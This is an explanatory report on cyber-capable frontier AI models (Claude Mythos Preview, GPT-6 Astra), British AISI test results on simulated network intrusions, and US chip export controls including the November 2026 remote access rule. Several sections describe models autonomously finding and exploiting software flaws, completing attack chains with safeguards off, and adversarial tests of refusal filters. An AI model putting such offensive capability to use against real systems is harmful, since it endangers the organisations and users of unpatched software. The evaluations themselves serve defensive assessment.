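# AI security in the United States, China and Europe: export controls, regulation and unequal access to frontier models

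## What are cyber-capable frontier models, and why does early access to them matter?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, built frontier models that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic gave its model only to chosen organisations (restricted release), while OpenAI sold its model widely but reserved the strongest hacking functions for a small group. Governments then had to decide how to deal with these cyber-capable models, which belonged to private companies in one country. The United States controls exports of the chips that run such models, China is building its own substitutes, and the European Union has laws that cover the models but has struggled to get access to them.

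### Flaws, exploits and patches

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash the program, read its data or take over the machine. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers weak procedures and internal controls. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to break in, and a patch is the developer's correction.

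A flaw that the software's developer does not know about has no patch and is called a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to fix it. SC Magazine's *Zero Day* explains that the term also refers to an attack that exploits such a flaw. Once the developer publishes a patch, the flaw is called an N-day. It is then publicly known, but attackers can still exploit it on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, found with foreign partners that attackers were still successfully exploiting some flaws two years after disclosure.

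Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that the model wrote working exploits from a flaw's public catalogue number and a pointer to the code change that fixed it. That work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. If attackers can do it in hours, an organisation that installs updates once a month is exposed to attack even when the developer has done everything right.

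A model that can find flaws in code helps both the maintainers who want to fix them and the intruders who want to exploit them. Even a working exploit has a defensive use, since it proves that a reported flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train its model specifically to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, developers will find it hard to build a model that is excellent at repairing software but poor at attacking it.

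Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, citing the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. As people had feared, fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, but they are now a standard part of defence. Goldstein is much more pessimistic in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an opinion piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. He notes that an attacker has to succeed only once, and an investor he interviewed pointed out that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws while people still repair them at human speed.

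The disagreement is mostly about the long-term outcome. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. On either view, who gets the model first matters a great deal. A defender's head start is the time between defenders' first use of a model and the general availability of comparable ability. Defenders with a head start can repair flaws before an attacker with a similar tool finds them, while those without one depend on others to repair the software they run.

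### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company had no plans to make it generally available. The statement gave three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model had chained several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

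The age of a flaw is a poor guide to its danger. Carlini and colleagues rate the FFmpeg flaw as less than critical and doubt that anyone could easily exploit it. To test the model, they placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy screened out trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

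Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was then selling to the public, had already found about 500 zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in open-source software. Mythos Preview's larger advance was in exploiting flaws. When Anthropic's researchers gave both models the same set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test setup lacked Firefox's sandbox, the layer that confines malicious code, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer. The company also says that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

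Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will later prove that it held those documents at the time but prove nothing about their contents. Specialists hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The headline figure of "thousands" is an extrapolation from that sample. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics would see a publicity stunt and could be partly right, but that it would be naive to dismiss the warning.

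A few weeks later, Anthropic researchers wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that a primary reason for withholding the model from general release was its skill at building exploits and joining them into complete attack chains. Anthropic said it first wanted safeguards that could detect and block dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less capable model.

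In the meantime, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The count of flaws is Anthropic's own and does not show how many have been fixed.

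### What British government testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results within days. It started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

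Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that human specialists would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

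Much of the later commentary left out AISI's caveat about the test conditions. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system, "Cooling Tower".

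In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. It is more certain that GPT-5.5 could complete the exercise, which means that Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model of this kind.

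AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. It is hard to say how far above, because the suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt.

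### The "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI grades its models under a set of internal rules that it calls the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it made the designation, the first for any of its models. Under the wording in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

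- it can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The evidence came from OpenAI's own evaluation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI discounted the result because the model might have seen the answers in training. The company then tested Astra on 20 newer flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra exploited them far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

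OpenAI handled its model differently from Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with a defensive programme named Daybreak Blue to follow. Ordinary customers get a version that should refuse such work. In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of monitoring have to catch the rest, so this form of release relies heavily on filters that Anthropic did not yet consider ready in April.

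Independent evidence on Astra arrived on 1 December and partly answers the question AISI had left open in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Starting without login credentials, the models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median successful run of GPT-6.2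 Astra cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the result's limits. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which is probably the most relevant point for an organisation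 with no round-the-clock security team.

There is less evidence from real attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The article gives no totals and does not identify the models the attackers used, so the increase cannot be attributed to Mythos or Astra.

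### Chips, rented computing power and models

A state that wants to keep such capabilities from a rival can act at three points.

A government can control the chips used for frontier models. Training and running these models takes large numbers of specialised processors, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border. The United States controls chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require licences for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Chip controls work slowly and indirectly, because they limit how much a rival can train and run in future but do not affect chips it already owns.

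A government can also control rented computing power. A company in one country can use chips in another country's data centre over a network, without any chip crossing a border. A rule about shipping goods therefore does not automatically cover this remote access, and a government that wants to restrict it has to regulate the firm that rents out the machines.

Or it can control the model, which depends heavily on how the developer supplies it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copy. This applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and sell only access to the model as a service. Customers send requests and receive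 answers, and the developer can monitor the requests, refuse some of them or close an account. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to its partners only in this way, through its own interface and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Control over a service is fast and precise, and the controller can reverse it overnight. It also gives governments a way to limit access, as Washington showed when it restricted two Anthropic models for some weeks in June 2026. But none of the three controls can replace the others. A country without advanced chips can still pay to use a foreign model, if the seller and the seller's government allow it. If it cannot buy access, a country with chips can build its own model, and any country can try to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers (distillation).

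### Testing, defending and buying

"Access" to a model has meant several things in 2026, and disputes about who had it often run them together.

Testing access lets a government body measure what a model could do if misused. AISI had this access in April, while Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, had held talks with Anthropic but tested nothing, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A tester may see more of a model than any customer does. AISI, for example, examined Astra with its safeguards switched off. Testing helps a government body judge how urgent the danger is and what advice to give, but it makes hospitals and banks safer only when somebody acts on that advice.

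The Glasswing partners received defensive access, which means they run the model on their own code and systems to find and fix flaws. People and organisations that use the partners' software also benefit. A French company with Windows computers, for example, gains from Microsoft's access without having any itself. It gains nothing for software it wrote in-house, or for an old industrial system whose maker is not in the programme.

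Commercial access is the ordinary purchase of a product, and its value to defenders is limited. Anyone who buys GPT-6 Astra gets an extremely capable model, but its filters should refuse advanced cyber work, and OpenAI warned that they would at first also interfere with legitimate defensive work. Access granted for defensive work can also be paid for. Glasswing partners had to be on Anthropic's list, and once their credits ran out they were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers, under which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the blocking filters, though the company still decides who qualifies.

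## How do American export controls on AI chips work?

A state can control chips, rented computing power and the models themselves. The United States began with chips in October 2022. An American company that wants to sell AI chips abroad has to establish whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the product, how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies it, which country it is going to and who will use it there. These questions were mainly about the buyer of the hardware until 19 November 2026, when they were extended to anyone who rents time on it.

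### Goods, countries and licences

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all goods of American origin and everything shipped from the United States. They also cover many foreign-made goods through two rules described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR cover a foreign product if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% if it is going to a sanctioned country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover a product with no American content if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that it can be enough for an American company to have designed the machines in the factory.

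The foreign direct product rule is the more important one for AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. BIS also applies the rule to Chinese products. In May 2025, BIS said in guidance summarised by Mondaq that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips in breach of the EAR, and that anyone who uses them therefore "risks violating" the rules.

BIS gives each type of controlled product a number on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. Some servers already have another number, for example because of their encryption. That number gets the suffix ".z" if the server also meets the thresholds for advanced computing.

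BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. A seller generally needs a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but name Macau separately. BIS exempts closer partners, in groups A:5 and A:6, from the licence requirement for chips even if they also belong to a D group, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

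Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is located. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company in Germany whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, just as it would for a company in Shanghai.

When a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which decides under a published standard. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application and often attaches conditions. A licence exception allows certain sales without an application. The same system applies when a foreign owner sends the goods to another country (a reexport) or when their use or user changes within one country (an in-country transfer). Some requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness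 that something is highly probable.

### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of a chip's work when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula contains a 2 because each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise, so multiplying speed by bit length puts arithmetic at different levels of precision on one scale.

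Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, the figure given in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. Since 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to bring a chip under entry 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

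### From the 2022 rules to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced licence requirements for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls this a sea change in American policy. BIS also created new foreign direct product rules and restricted the help that Americans could give with such technology anywhere in the world, even when no product covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) was involved.

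The first limits were based on both a chip's processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections. BIS closed this route a year later. It replaced interconnect speed with performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. The new rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It also required a licence for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wording whose meaning came into dispute three years later.

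In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in the world and then relaxed the requirement according to a system of tiers:

- In Tier 1, recipients in 18 countries could get chips under a licence exception, provided that they and their parent companies had their headquarters within the group.
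- Tier 2 consisted of all countries not in the other two tiers. Sellers needed a licence, an exception or a data centre that BIS had approved in advance, and BIS limited how many chips some of these data centres could receive in each country.
- Tier 3 consisted of China, Russia and other embargoed countries, to which shipments stayed essentially prohibited.

A customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip). The rule also introduced a control on the weights of some models.

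Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The older controls on China, on Chinese-owned companies everywhere and on most of the Middle East remained in force. The replacement took 18 months, and until then the Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor rescinded.

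### Sales of the H20 and H200 to China

The US government changed its policy on direct sales to China several times in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to fit within the 2023 limits. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed a deal for Nvidia to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but more memory.

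On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Sellers still need a licence and must meet several conditions. The text in the Federal Register (2026) caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount that its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance.

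The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, so that nobody unauthorised can use the chips remotely. BIS had already put similar terms into licences for the Middle East, which usually barred Chinese companies from physical or remote access to the chips. But BIS can attach such terms only to sales that need a licence, and sales to Malaysia or Singapore generally did not need one unless the buyer was Chinese-owned.

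### The remote access rule of November 2026

By the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

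BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop both. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping the usual prior consultation. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

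The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips to which such companies have access. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

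A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary, because the supplier must identify the customer's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the requirement also extends to a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as one, even if the links are purely digital. The de minimis rule does not exempt chips built into foreign-made equipment.

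If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, because BIS classes the change as an in-country transfer. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original import, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

Suppliers must check a data centre's customers by obtaining its own screening records, including information on whether persons in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation,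 according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must only make recommendations, so one that also generates text, images or software does not qualify.

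Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. National Law Review observes that chips installed there have never been exported, so the new section, as written, does not cover computing power rented from them. American companies have no corresponding exemption abroad, so an American cloud provider may need a licence to serve a Chinese company from Frankfurt, even though this rule would not require one for the same service from Virginia.

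BIS requires data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) or "face future export restrictions". It is unclear how this will work. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

### Southeast Asia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates

A separate part of the rule concerns chips that are diverted after delivery. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. When deciding on applications, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting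 the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, TPP and all parties for each shipment. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor's supplier needs a licence to sell it the same servers. The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to both. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

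The United Arab Emirates has had its own arrangement since July 2026, when BIS moved it from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners, in recognition of its military cooperation with Washington. Chip exports to A:5 countries normally need no licence, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these as UAE government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and any local company that BIS approves individually. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for individual approval. The November rule leaves this arrangement in place. Approved recipients can receive chips without a licence for the destination, but section 744.24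 still applies if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

A Chinese company might also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips under entry 3A090 unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule removes several ways of showing this for chips whose designer is located, or has a parent company, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. Designers that BIS has approved are exempt from this change. The rule also affects friendly countries, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

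### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, removing the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement, two licence exceptions, the special approval scheme for data centres and the control on model weights (National Law Review, 2026).

BIS has kept one important part of the Diffusion Rule, the extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination in the world. Morrison Foerster calls the decision to keep it a major development. Without the extension, a chip made in Taiwan and sold directly to a data centre in Europe might fall outside the EAR, and BIS would have less basis for controlling how the data centre uses it.

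### A European data centre with a Chinese customer

BIS does not convert its threshold into numbers of chips, but the calculation is easy. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay just below the limit and 758 exceed it. National Law Review has made the same calculation for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
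| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An installation of 758 chips is small by industry standards. It fits into 95 eight-chip servers, which draw roughly one megawatt in total, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half the amount that the Diffusion Rule exempted, though the two are not strictly comparable, because the Diffusion Rule counted what one customer bought in a year and the new threshold counts the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use at one time.

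Suppose a German company runs a data centre with 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese software company. Germany is in group A:5, so the German company needed no licence to receive the chips, but it must now identify its customer's ultimate parent. Since the parent is in China, all 800 chips count. At 15,832 TPP each, they total 12,665,600 TPP, which is over the threshold. The total would be the same if the company rented 400 chips to each of two Chinese customers.

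Whether the data centre needs a licence then depends on what the customer does with the chips. If the customer only uses them to rank products for an online shop, the exclusion may apply, once someone has made the required report to BIS. If the customer trains a chatbot and the service began before the rule was published, the data centre must either obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue or cut the customer back to 757 chips, which is below the new threshold. If the data centre first took on the customer after 19 November, the 90-day period does not apply, and it needed a licence before the service began.

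Even if the customer leaves, the German company will have more paperwork. Its supplier will want to see its screening records before delivering the next servers, and those records must also show whether any European customer is training models for a Chinese company. A data centre that refuses to share them may struggle to buy any American chips.

BIS states in the introduction to the new rule that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in China already applies when a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. The customer in the example has 40%, so this reading does not cover it. But a data centre with 400 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese company violates the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it, even though the data centre is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

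### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

BIS used to advise companies that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS now tells companies the opposite, but lawyers widely cited the earlier guidance, which WilmerHale quotes, and cloud companies relied on it.

BIS also supported a bill that would give it this power explicitly. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. Critics of the November rule can reasonably ask why BIS wanted new legislation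 if the 2018 Act was already sufficient.

BIS's answer is that the rule formally requires a licence for the export or transfer of chips and servers, and the computing service only determines when that licence is needed. BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. This argument seems fairly strong when applied to new sales, because an American supplier that ships servers to a data centre it knows will serve a Chinese company is making an ordinary export with a known end use.

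The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed, because they do not move or change owner. BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use, but a court might doubt that renting an existing machine to a new customer transfers it. Jones Day concludes that the United States now requires licences based on services provided through the use of items, which is very close to what the earlier guidance said the EAR did not cover.

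BIS's claim about the past is the hardest to defend. It writes that the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company itself receives the chips, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. BIS's own policy statement of May 2025 counts against them. In it, BIS addressed data centres that train models for Chinese companies, and warned of possible violations only where the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq noted at the time that BIS did not say that providing chips to train models for Chinese companies was a violation in itself. If the 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user, it is odd that BIS did not mention it.

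Data centres with large Chinese customers have to act before the question is settled. A company that discloses its past contracts gives BIS evidence of a violation under a disputed reading of the law. If it says nothing, it may still have to describe the same contracts when it applies for a licence to continue them.

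## Have the chip controls held back Chinese AI?

Supporters argue that the controls leave Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips than they would otherwise have. They say this shortage reduces training, experiments and the capacity to run finished models for users, so Chinese models arrive later, perform worse or reach fewer people. All the evidence for each step is indirect, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

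Unfilled orders and high prices would support the first step. It would be wrong if Chinese companies could get most of the chips they want by smuggling, renting or making them. If the last step is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as the gap in chips widens. If they kept pace for several years despite a widening gap, that would be evidence against it. Beijing also limits imports of American chips, so the American controls are not the only cause of the shortage.

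### How much computing power China has

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The unit ignores memory, which matters a lot for some work. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but it fetches data from memory so quickly that it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies get chips, including chips they use in other countries:

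| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is roughly an eighth of the computing power that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and falling. Its figure is lower because it counts only chips that the companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Slightly more than half of ChinaTalk's total comes from smuggling and renting, the two figures it is least confident in. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing power China's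 AI companies would need for the models they train and run, and also arrived at 2.8 million. He concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

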